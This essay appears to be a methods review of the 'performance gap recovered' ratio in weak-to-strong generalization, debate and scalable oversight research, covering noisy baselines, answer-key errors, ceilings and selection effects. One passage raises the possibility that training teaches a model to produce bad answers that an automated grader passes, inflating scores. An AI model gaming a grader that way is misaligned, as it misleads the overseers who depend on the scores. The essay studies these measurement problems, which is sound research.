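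Freedman and colleagues also noticed a problem that a larger trial wouldn't solve. The trial adjusted for a single cholesterol measurement, but cholesterol varies a lot within the same person. Adjusting for a noisy measurement removes too little of the effect, so the proportion explained comes out too low even if cholesterol accounts for the whole effect. Random errors in the reference labels don't bias PGR in this way because they cancel in the ratio.

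A later simulation study, *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio* (Freedman, 2001), compared Fieller intervals with delta-method intervals for this ratio. The Fieller intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to 95% and gave the validation test more power. The ratio's numerator and denominator are typically highly correlated, as PGR's often are because both contain the weak score. Freedman concluded that the ratio would probably be of limited use in clinical trials.

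Psychologists use a similar ratio called the proportion mediated, which is the share of one variable's effect on another that passes through an intermediate step. An example is the share of a training program's benefit that comes from higher motivation. Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer (1995), in *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures*, simulated samples of between 10 and 5,000 people with many combinations of effect sizes. They needed at least 500 people to estimate the proportion mediated and its variance accurately. With only 50 people, the standard error formulas for the mediated effect itself, which involves no division, already agreed closely with each other in most cases.

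They also studied the ratio of the mediated effect to the rest of the effect. In PGR terms, this is (s − w)/(c − s), the recovered part of the gap divided by the unrecovered part. Its denominator is smaller than the whole gap whenever the student has recovered something. The estimates didn't become stable until the sample size reached 2,000.

The threshold of 500 has become a rule of thumb, but it comes from particular effect sizes and doesn't transfer directly to test items. In the table of Fieller intervals, 300 items are plenty for one gap, while 1,000 are barely enough for another. The 4-standard-error rule transfers more easily because it accounts for both the gap and the noise.

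Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017) ran newer simulations in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* and recommended dropping both ratios. They preferred dividing the mediated effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is much less likely to be close to zero. They also found that the two ratios were still the most common effect sizes in published mediation studies.

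Warnings seem to have had limited effect on practice. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found 21 papers that reported the proportion mediated from samples of fewer than 500 people. It also notes that the proportion can be large even when the underlying effects are too small to matter. Similarly, a student model can recover 90% of a performance gap that is only half a point wide.

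### What do published error bars include?

Published error bars for PGR often leave out the uncertainty in the baselines. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, for example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained students on labels from several weak models. They ran each student three times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of its score and its PGR, but they reported the weak model and ceiling scores without error bars.

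The arithmetic suggests that they treated the baselines as exact. On a task of picking out details such as restaurant names from a user's request, the ceiling scored 0.748 and GPT-2-Large scored 0.660, a gap of 0.088. Dividing the standard deviation of the student's score, 0.011, by this gap gives 0.125, exactly the error bar they report for PGR. The same calculation reproduces 18 of the 20 error bars for students with a single supervisor, to within rounding, and gives slightly larger values than the other two.

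In these tables, the error bars on PGR are generally larger where the gap is smaller. On SciQ, where the gaps were 17 to 21 points, the error bars for single-supervisor students ranged from 0.024 to 0.087. On the restaurant-name task, where the gaps were 7 to 10 points, they ranged from 0.084 to 0.715. The student with the largest error bar had a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. Its scores varied unusually widely between seeds, by 0.059, and dividing by the gap of 0.083 made that variation twelve times larger.

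An extra round of training on the same task raised the best method's average PGR from 0.668 to 0.705, while the average score used to calculate it rose by 0.3 points, from 0.721 to 0.724. After this training, the three seeds had PGRs of 0.490, 0.813 and 0.813. All three models improved, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but the difference between seeds is much larger than the gain.

Their error bars leave out two things, one of which is the variation in the ceiling score between training runs. Suppose this variation is as large as the student's, with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging three student runs gives PGR a standard error of 0.58σ/G. Including the variation in a single ceiling run raises this to 0.76σ/G when PGR is 0.5 and doubles it to 1.15σ/G when PGR is 1. Variation in the weak score arguably doesn't need to be included, because the student learned from that particular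 supervisor.

The other source of uncertainty is the choice of test items. All seeds are scored on the same test, so the spread between them doesn't measure how the scores would change on different questions. For the GPT-2-Large supervisor on SciQ, with the added confidence term, Cui and colleagues report a PGR of 0.614 ± 0.029. The paper doesn't give the disagreement rates, but 21%, 28% and 16% are rough guesses based on the invented 20-point example. With those rates and 1,000 scored items, the standard error from the choice of items alone would be about 0.06, twice the published figure.

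The published error bars are not necessarily too narrow, because they are standard deviations of single runs, which are larger than the standard error of a three-run average. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could easily be half the estimate or several times as large.

Franz discusses a related shortcut, which divides the standard error of the numerator by the denominator as if the denominator were exact. For PGR, this accounts for errors in s − w but not in the gap, so it is harmless when the gap is well measured but fails when the gap is close to zero. In the small-gap example with 1,000 items and a clean key, the shortcut gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.94. This is slightly wider than the Fieller interval because the shortcut ignores that errors in the numerator and denominator partly offset each other. With 300 items, it gives −0.3 to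 1.3, much narrower than the Fieller interval of −2.3 to 3.3.

Burns and colleagues give no error bars in their ImageNet table. One of their graphs for the language tasks has error bars, which show the standard error across tasks and pairs of models. That measures how much PGR varies from one setting to another, and it mixes real differences between tasks with noise in each ratio, so readers can't use it to judge whether any single PGR is reliable.

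## What changes when the ceiling is a human expert or a perfect score?

Random errors in the answer key cancel out of PGR only when researchers score the ceiling against that key too. If they fix the ceiling at 100%, random errors make PGR too low, and the bias is largest when the weak baseline is already good. The same thing happens when the ceiling is a group of experts who also wrote the key, because they automatically score 100% against it. An overseer who is more accurate than the experts can then get a PGR well below 1.

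### A perfect score as the ceiling

Suppose the weak baseline's true accuracy on a true-or-false test is 90%, the student's is 95%, and the study uses 100% as its ceiling. The student has closed half the gap between the weak baseline and a perfect score, so the true ratio is 0.5. If a random 5% of the answer key is wrong, the observed scores are 86% and 90.5%, and the observed ratio is 4.5/14, or 0.32. The errors shrink the student's gain only slightly, from 5 points to 4.5, but they widen the gap from 10 points to 14 because the weak score falls while the ceiling stays at 100%.

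In general, the observed ratio is the true share of headroom closed, (s − w)/(1 − w), multiplied by

(1 − 2η)(1 − w) / [(1 − 2η)(1 − w) + η]

This factor is below 1 for any key error rate between 0 and 50%. It equals 1 − η/(1 − B), where B is the weak baseline's observed score. In the example, that is 1 − 5/14, or 0.64, and half of 0.64 is 0.32. The factor is also the ratio a flawless student would get on average, since even that student scores only 1 − η against the key.

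| Key error rate | Weak baseline 50% | Weak baseline 70% | Weak baseline 90% | Weak baseline 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

With a weak baseline of 95% and a key error rate η of 5%, even a flawless student appears to close less than half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Using 1 − η as the ceiling instead of 1 would remove the bias, but researchers can do this only if they know η.

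A recent measure called "safety headroom closed" uses a perfect score of 1 as its ceiling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each benchmark, they divide the trained model's improvement by the distance from the untrained model's score to 1. They then take the geometric mean across the three to five benchmarks for each behavior. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

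Many of these benchmarks have no answer key in the usual sense. A rule or a language model grades what the trained model wrote, so the errors are in the grading. Let f be the share of good answers that the grader fails, and g the share of bad answers that it passes. If both are the same for every model, then

observed score = (1 − f − g)a + g

and the factor becomes 1 − f/(1 − B). A grader that passes some bad answers but never fails a good one doesn't bias the ratio at all, because a perfect model still scores 100%. A grader that fails some good answers makes the ratio too low.

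Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it. If the grader fails 5% of good answers, a method can appear to close at most about 90% of the headroom when the untrained model scores 50%, and 50% when it scores 90%. They set the upper limit to leave room for improvement, and it also keeps this bias from getting worse.

Random grading errors can't explain the difference between the 85% for deception and the human researchers' 20%. The true share for deception can't exceed 100%, so the errors can't have multiplied it by less than 0.85. The same factor applies to the human researchers' share, which would be at most 24% without the errors.

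Other factors could explain why the automated methods scored higher than the human researchers. The automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards, and the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Grading errors may also differ between models. If training teaches a model to write bad answers that the grader passes, its score rises without real improvement. However, the methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw and, for almost every behavior, in longer simulated conversations, so at least part of the improvement is real.

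One experiment in the same study has a measured reference instead. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, to 65% in an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If the early version had started at 30% (an invented number), Sonnet's data would have recovered 35 of the 42 points gained by the full training, or 83%, but only 35 of the 70 points needed for a perfect score, or 50%. Both figures would be correct, but the 83% compares two ways of training the model, while the 50% shows how much bad behavior is left.

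### When the experts wrote the answer key

To reach a ceiling of 100%, a system must get every correctly labeled item right and also repeat every mistake in the key. No real model does this, but the people who wrote the key do. If a study uses their answers as both the reference and the ceiling, the ceiling is circular because their answers are being scored against themselves.

Suppose experts answer a true-or-false test and are right 90% of the time, and their answers become the key, so η is 10%. An unaided judge is right 60% of the time and an assisted judge 85%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The true PGR is 25/30, or 0.83. Against the key, the unaided judge scores 58%, the assisted judge 78% and the experts 100%, so the observed PGR is 20/42, or 0.48.

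| Assisted judge | True accuracy | Score against the key | True PGR | Observed PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than the experts | 85% | 78% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| More accurate than the experts | 95% | 86% | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Gives the experts' answers, mistakes included | 90% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a circular ceiling, a judge who never makes a mistake scores 0.76, while one who copies all the experts' mistakes scores 1. This is awkward for research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors), where the goal is judgments better than any expert could make alone. A method that achieves this scores lower than one that only imitates the experts.

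The usual remedy is to score a second group of experts against the first group's key. If the second group is also right 90% of the time and the two groups' mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the items. The ceiling is then 82%, and PGR is 20/24, or 0.83, the correct value.

But experts who trained together tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both groups are wrong on the same 5% of items, instead of the 1% that chance would produce. They then agree on 90% of the items, and PGR falls to 20/32, or 0.63. This is better than the circular 0.48 but still too low.

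### Researchers as the ceiling in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a second group of this kind for a task where nobody can look up the right answer. They tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers rated model-written proposals, with four assigned to each group of proposals. The four split into two pairs, and the researchers in each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

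Each label in the key comes from a single researcher. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if that researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs. For the ceiling, Baig and colleagues used the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Those scores agreed with the key on 77% of the 85 pairs that could be checked this way. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60%.

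TASTE doesn't use PGR, but it's easy to calculate with random guessing, at 50%, as the weak baseline. Fable 5 recovered 10 of the 27 percentage points between guessing and the researchers, a PGR of 0.37. With a perfect score as the ceiling, PGR would be 10/50, or 0.20. Baig and colleagues give another estimate of human agreement, 83%, from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. With that as the ceiling, PGR would be 10/33, or 0.30.

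A model could score higher than 77%. If every researcher picks the better proposal with the same accuracy and their mistakes are independent, an agreement rate of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with the key on 87% of the pairs and get a PGR of about 1.36. So a model could show that it is better than the researchers, which a circular ceiling would have ruled out.

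The researchers who wrote the key were probably more accurate than those who checked it, because the benchmark kept only the judgments the writers were confident in. If the key is 95% accurate, the checkers are right about 80% of the time. PGR is still 0.37, because the model and the checkers are scored against the same key. But a PGR of 1 would then mean matching about 80% accuracy instead of 87%.

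These calculations assume that one proposal in each pair really is better. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, both of which are mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. A further 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, in which case neither need be wrong. For pairs like these, a model's judgments can be more or less similar to the researchers', but it's unclear what it would mean for them to be more accurate.

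The filtering also made the ratio possible. Before discussion and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, 3 points above guessing. Even after the filtering, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's PGR could be anywhere from 0 to 0.74. That range doesn't include any uncertainty in the 77%.

### Expert scores from another study

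Recruiting experts is expensive, and the two older sandwiching studies took their ceilings from existing results. Both used the reading test QuALITY, whose expert scores come from the people who built it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They had several annotators read each story without a time limit and made the majority answer the key. They then asked three new readers to answer each of 367 questions. Their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on the harder half of the test. This ceiling is not circular, because the new readers had no part in writing the key, though they may well have misread the same sentences as the first group.

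Bowman and colleagues used the 93.5% as their expert score on QuALITY and got a PGR of 0.63. But the 93.5% comes from a vote among three people, while the other two scores in the ratio are averages for individuals. They also report results for votes among four participants, with more weight for confident answers. These votes were right 50.0% of the time without the assistant and 86.0% with it, which gives a PGR of 36/43.5, or 0.83. Part of the gap between 0.63 and 1 therefore comes from comparing individuals with a group.

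Bowman and colleagues describe the 90.0% expert score on MMLU as the hypothesized performance of a committee of experts. No experts had taken the test and been scored against the key. If 90% is the committee's true accuracy and 5% of the key is wrong at random, the committee would score about 85.7% against the key. PGR would then be 18.2/28.5, or about 0.64, instead of 0.55. If the ceiling were a perfect score, PGR would be 18.2/42.8, or 0.43.

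The full sandwiching design has a more demanding ceiling than any of these. Bowman and colleagues describe a design in which experts also supervise a model, and researchers compare it with the non-experts' model. An expert working with a capable model may do better than an expert alone. If so, a PGR based on unaided experts overstates how much non-expert supervision can achieve. Bowman and colleagues left the experts out to keep their first experiment simple, but note that this makes it harder to measure the best performance an expert could get from the model.

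The choice of ceiling matters even more for Khan and colleagues. In their human experiments, people who had not read the story were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models about the answer. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. For the ceiling, the paper cites the 89% from the harder half of QuALITY and calls it a lower bound. It doesn't give a PGR for the human judges, but the arithmetic is simple:

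| Ceiling | PGR for debate with human judges |
|---|---|
| 89%, the readers in the original QuALITY study | 28/29 = 0.97 |
| 92.5%, a model judge that could read the story | 28/32.5 = 0.86 |
| 100%, a perfect score | 28/40 = 0.70 |

Debate seems to close almost all of the gap when the ceiling is 89%, but nearly a third of the gap remains when the ceiling is 100%.

There are good reasons to think 89% is too low. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all the untimed readers had got right, so those readers score 100% on them by construction. Khan and colleagues also required that the question writer's own answer match the key and that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the story get the question right. New readers would probably make a few mistakes, but fewer than on the harder half as a whole. New readers would also choose between two answers instead of the original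 four, which makes the questions easier. However, the 89% is again the score of a three-person vote, and a single reader would probably score lower.

The judges' results also suggest that the 89% ceiling is too low. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's judgments of the debates, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With the same 60% baseline and 89% ceiling, the pooled judgments would have a PGR of about 1.2 to 1.3, though pooling might change the baseline too, so these ratios aren't exact. If people who have never seen the story can reach 95%, careful readers probably can too, so the true PGR for a single judge is likely closer to 0.8 than to 0.97.

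Errors in the answer key explain little of this range. After the strict filtering, the key should be very accurate, and even 1% random errors would make PGR only about 2.5% too low with a ceiling of 100%. The weak baseline is less certain, because the 60% comes from 24 questions and the 88% from a different set of 47. If the baseline were 5 points higher or lower, PGR would hardly change with a ceiling of 89%, but would range from 0.66 to 0.73 with a ceiling of 100%.

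### Debate without an expert ceiling

More recent work on debate has moved to tasks that a computer can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic argues for or against it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The answer key comes from hidden tests for the programs and from an exact match for the puzzles, so no expert takes part.

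Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well just by accepting everything. In one of those three pairs, the judge scored 0.692 with consultancy and 0.833 with debate on 976 programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues report these differences without dividing by a gap, so they set no official ceiling. But they also gave the same transcripts to a larger judge, the model that had written the solutions. Its scores can serve as ceilings, with the smaller judge's consultancy score as the weak baseline.

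| Ceiling | Macro-F1 | PGR for debate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge with consultancy | 0.805 | 1.25 |
| Larger judge with debate | 0.837 | 0.97 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 0.46 |

The same result can therefore give a PGR of 0.46 or 1.25. The small judge with a critic beat the large judge without one and did almost as well as the large judge with one, though both still made many mistakes. Each row is a reasonable way to describe the result, but a reader who saw only the ratio couldn't tell which row it came from.

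Random key errors don't change macro-F1 linearly, as they do accuracy, so they don't cancel exactly, but in practice the difference can be small. In an invented example where 74% of the solutions are correct and 10% of the key is wrong at random, a PGR of 0.65 stays at about 0.65 if the ceiling is another judge scored against the same key. If the ceiling is a perfect score, the PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

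Automatic tests also contain many errors. Elasky and colleagues originally used BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks. An audit that relied mainly on language models found problems in 646 of them, including ambiguous instructions and tests that reject correct programs. In a check of its accuracy, the audit found nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave the files different names, and the judge rightly accepted them, but the test marked them as wrong.

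These errors correlate with the judge's answers. In the earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, judges who read a debate accepted 90% of the solutions that the tests rejected, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to faulty instructions and tests rather than to a weakness in debate. If they are right, judges who read a debate were marked wrong for correct judgments that the other judges didn't make, and a PGR calculated from those scores would be too low, perhaps even negative. A strong judge scored against the same tests would also have lost some of those points, which would lower the ceiling and offset part of the bias, but a ceiling fixed at 100% would provide no such offset.

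## Can the ratio rank methods or be averaged across tasks?

On a single task with fixed baselines, PGR puts methods in the same order as their raw scores, so an error in the baseline gap G can't change which method comes first. Such an error can change the order when PGR is averaged over several tasks, because the mean weights each task in proportion to 1/G, and a task with a tiny gap can determine which method ranks first. If researchers try many methods on one test set and report the best, its PGR will usually be too high, and by more when the gap is small.

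### Ranking methods on one task

Suppose methods A and B have the same weak baseline and the same ceiling. Their PGRs differ by

PGR of A − PGR of B = (student score of A − student score of B) / G

Both methods' PGRs are divided by the same observed gap, G, so as long as G is positive, it affects only the size of the difference between them. If errors in the reference labels make a 4-point gap look like 2 points, a lead of 0.1 becomes a lead of 0.2, but the same method leads. If the observed gap is negative, dividing by it reverses the ranking, and the worst method gets the highest PGR.

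Errors in the students' own scores can still change their ranking. On a true-or-false test where 5% of the answer key is wrong, a student that answers 80% of the miskeyed items correctly loses 3 points, while one that answers half of them correctly loses nothing. If the first student is really 2 points better, it will look 1 point worse. Ranking by raw accuracy instead of PGR gives the same wrong order.

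In practice the baselines often differ between methods. For example, students of different sizes have different ceilings. In the ImageNet experiment by Burns and colleagues, the ViT-B/8 student was more accurate than the ResNet-50 student but had the lower PGR, because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

The supervisors can differ as well. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared several ways of learning from a group of weak models and calculated each method's PGR from the average scores of its own supervisors and ceilings. On satellite images, their method, RAVEN, scored 29.5% with three supervisors, and co-supervised learning scored 28.7%. But co-supervised learning had the higher PGR, 13.2% against 10.1%. It trains each supervisor on only some of the data, which evidently made those supervisors less accurate, so its PGR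 was measured from a lower baseline. If both PGRs were calculated with the study's standard weak baseline of 26.2% and ceiling of 59.7%, RAVEN would lead by about 9.8% to 7.5%.

### Averaging over several tasks

Suppose a study has two tasks, one with a baseline gap of 20 points and one with a gap of 2. Method A gains 12 points on the wide-gap task and nothing on the narrow-gap task. Method B gains 10 points and 1 point. (All the numbers are invented.)

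| | PGR, 20-point gap | PGR, 2-point gap | Mean PGR | Summed gains / summed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0/2 = 0 | 0.30 | 12/22 = 0.55 |
| Method B | 10/20 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 11/22 = 0.50 |

Mean PGR is much higher for B, while the ratio of summed gains is slightly higher for A. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the tasks differently. Mean PGR weights the tasks equally, so one point gained on the narrow-gap task counts as much as ten on the wide-gap task. In the ratio of sums, a point counts the same on either task, so the wide-gap task's PGR gets ten elevenths of the weight.

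The mean PGR is much noisier than the ratio of sums, though. If each gain has an independent standard error of 1 point and the gaps are exact, B's mean PGR has a standard error of 0.25, more than its lead over A. The ratio of sums has a standard error of 0.06.

An error in one denominator can also reverse a ranking by mean PGR. Suppose the true gaps on two tasks are 20 and 4 points. Method A gains 12 points on the first task and 1 on the second, while method B gains 10 and 1.3, so A leads by 0.43 to 0.41. If label errors lower the ceiling on the second task by 2 points and change no other score, B leads by 0.58 to 0.55.

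This can't happen with the ratio of sums, since all methods share the summed gap. It also can't happen with a geometric mean, such as the one Chen and colleagues use. The geometric mean of two PGRs is the square root of the product of the gains divided by the square root of the product of the gaps, and the denominator is the same for every method. But a geometric mean is unsuitable if a student falls below its supervisor, because that PGR is negative, and a gain of zero on one task makes the average zero.

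The ratio of sums has a weakness too, because random key errors change how much each task counts. They shrink each task's gain and gap by that task's own factor of 1 − 2η, so tasks with worse keys count for less. That weighting might be reasonable, but the researchers didn't choose it. In the mean of the PGRs, the factor cancels within each task, so on average the errors leave the mean about where it was.

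Real studies contain contrasts as sharp as the one in the invented example. Jeon and colleagues trained two students using three small supervisors, which scored 25.7% on average on questions from a US medical exam. With RAVEN, the 7-billion-parameter student gained 0.8 points out of a gap of 1.9, for a PGR of 43%. The 70-billion-parameter student gained 2.0 points out of a gap of 10.7, for a PGR of 19%. The larger student gained more than twice as much but had less than half the PGR. In a mean of the two PGRs, a point gained by the smaller student counts 5.6 times as much as a point gained by the larger one.

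Relative improvements in PGR can also make small differences sound large. The paper reports that RAVEN improved PGR on image tasks by 55% over the best comparable method. RAVEN's mean PGR was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for that method, and its mean accuracy was 1.8 points higher, at 51.5% compared with 49.7%.

### Medians

Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their 22 language tasks, which is a sensible way to limit the effect of extreme ratios from tasks with narrow gaps. A task with a PGR of −30 lowers the median no more than one with a PGR of −0.3.

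A method could fail badly on ten of 22 tasks and still have an excellent median, because the median depends only on the middle results. The confidence term raised the median sharply, but on some datasets it did little or made things worse. Burns and colleagues plot every dataset separately so that readers can find these cases.

Medians are also awkward for comparing two methods, because the two medians may come from different tasks, and the method with the higher median may do worse on most tasks. For example, if method A has PGRs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on three tasks and method B has 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, A has the higher median but B is better on two of the three.

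### Dropping saturated tasks

Sometimes all the models do so well on a task that almost no gap is left. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found this when it repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models. A Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including the original 22. EleutherAI measured AUC instead of accuracy and used each student's agreement with the weak labels, not the answer key, to decide when to stop training.

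On four of the datasets (three about ethics and one, OpenBookQA, about elementary science), the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is therefore at most 0.001, so an error of 0.0005 in the student's score changes PGR by at least 0.5. EleutherAI left these four out of its other results and found a positive PGR on the remaining 21.

Excluding those tasks seems reasonable, but it means the results describe only tasks on which a small supervisor leaves room for improvement. On the four excluded tasks, weak supervision worked about as well as anyone could want.

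However, a cutoff based on high scores only works if the key has very few errors. By the earlier AUC formula, random errors in 1% of the labels listed for each class would limit even a perfect model to 0.99. So these four keys must have very few random errors, unless the models learned to reproduce them. On a true-or-false test with 3% random errors, three perfect models would all score about 97%. The task would be just as saturated and its PGR would be pure noise, but a cutoff of 0.999 would not flag it.

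EleutherAI also tested the confidence term from the original study and calls the evidence that it helps weak. The term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a one-sided t-test for a positive mean effect gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the rank of each difference instead of its exact size, gave p = 0.079.

A plain sign test, which counts only wins and losses, would give p = 0.013. The Wilcoxon test disagrees because it also ranks the differences by size. Its result implies that the five losses were mostly among the larger differences, so the confidence term seems to help a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. Neither the count of 16 wins in 21 nor the mean shows both how often the method won and by how much. The sign test also assumes 21 independent datasets, which is doubtful when several come from the same families. EleutherAI didn't expect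 much of an effect, since the confidence term made little difference at these model sizes in the original study.

One of EleutherAI's charts shows the PGR of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the strong model's internal activations. EleutherAI notes that the chart cuts off some extremely low values. This keeps the rest of the chart readable, but a reader can't tell whether a missing point comes from a terrible probe or an ordinary one on a dataset with a narrow gap. To compare probe settings, EleutherAI instead plotted the difference between each probe's AUC and that of the weak labels, which avoids the problem because it involves no division.

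### Leaving the ratio blank

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) tests ways of filtering or reweighting weak labels by how consistently the supervisor gave them. It calls PGR invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, and prints a dash instead of a value. The table shows three tasks on which Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The last two columns apply the formula even where the paper has a dash.

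| Task | Weak | Plain student | Student with filtering | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 89.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 9.3 | −2.0 |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 89.4% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.6% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | −2.4 | −1.1 |

Guo and Yang are right to print a dash instead of the PGR for HellaSwag and ETHICS. The formula would give the plain student on ETHICS a PGR of nearly 8, even though it scored 22.5 points below its supervisor. But the filtered student on HellaSwag, which beat both baselines, also gets a dash, so readers have to look at the accuracies to tell the two results apart.

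The rule's cutoff is also odd because it depends only on the sign of the observed gap. On HellaSwag, the weak model beat the ceiling by 0.3 points, or 15 of 5,000 questions, and the paper leaves the PGR column blank. On GSM8K, the ceiling beat the weak model by about 13 of 1,319 questions, and the paper reports PGRs of −2.432 for the plain student and +0.847 for one trained with reweighted labels, though their accuracies differ by only 3.2 points. When the true gap is zero, the observed gap will be positive by chance about half the time, so the rule will keep many of the worst cases. A Fieller interval for the GSM8K figures would probably be unbounded.

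### Going back to accuracy

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) uses accuracy in the main text and puts PGR in an appendix, saying that its variations between weak models "do not provide meaningful insights". One of the paper's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, shows why. A supervisor scored 11.6% and its student 10.0%, a difference of 8 questions out of 500. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was only 31 questions, so PGR was −25.8%.

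Accuracy has no denominator to go wrong, but it also doesn't tell readers how much there was to gain. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter student with three different supervisors:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Best student's accuracy | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 60.1% | 34.9 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 63.8% | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 68.4% | 8.9 |

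The best supervisor produced the most accurate student, but the worst supervisor's student gained the most points. The PGRs were all between 71% and 79%, so each student recovered roughly the same share of the available improvement. I think most readers would want to know that, and the ratio is fairly steady with gaps of 12 points or more on 1,319 questions.

### Counting failures

Another way to avoid averaging ratios is to count how often they are negative. Jeon and colleagues trained students on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, which the weak supervisor had not seen in training. They report that the student performed worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

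A count like this depends on the sign of each PGR and ignores its size. The count of 11 comes from averaging the PGRs from two versions of the experiment. Of the 19 PGRs, 6 were negative with a standard pretrained supervisor and 14 were negative with supervisors whose final layer the researchers had retrained. The spatter corruption had PGRs of 3.00% and −3.18%, so it counts as a failure because of an average of −0.09%, or about 0.02 points of accuracy. For fog, the printed PGR of −2.75% doesn't match the printed accuracies, which put the student slightly ahead of its supervisor. If the accuracies are right, the count is 10.

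Even in the worst case, glass blur, the student lost only about 1.8 points. The broader finding still holds, since students gained little or nothing on most of the corruptions and the results varied little between runs.

The size of the gap also complicates the comparison with clean photographs. With the pretrained supervisor, PGR fell from 74% on clean photographs to 44% on oversaturated ones, even though the student's gain over its supervisor rose slightly, from about 5.7 points to 6.2. PGR fell because the gap grew from 7.7 points to 14.0, as the supervisor lost more accuracy than the ceiling did.

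### Picking the best of many methods

Suppose researchers try 100 methods, each producing one student, and score the students on 1,000 true-or-false questions, 50 of them miskeyed. All the students have the same true accuracy, and each answers about 40 of the miskeyed questions correctly, give or take 2.8 by chance. The student with the highest observed score will be the one that is wrong most often where the key is wrong. On average, it answers about 33 of those questions correctly instead of 40, which puts its observed score about 1.4 percentage points above a typical student's.

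The method that happens to benefit from errors in the answer key is no better than the others, but its PGR is 0.07 too high when the observed gap is 20 points and 0.35 too high when the gap is 4 points. The choice of test questions can also shift a method's PGR by chance, even when the key is perfect.

Testing on new questions would remove the advantage a winning method got from matching random label errors by chance, because it wouldn't be expected to match the next set. If the same annotators labeled the new questions, the method would keep any advantage it got from learning their habits. Picking the top-scoring method favors both kinds of advantage, and scores on the original test don't show which kind a method has.

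### A contest run by AI agents

The most extreme case of selection so far is probably the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel on weak-to-strong training, sharing findings and code through a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Over five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the copies raised PGR on chat preferences to 0.97. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

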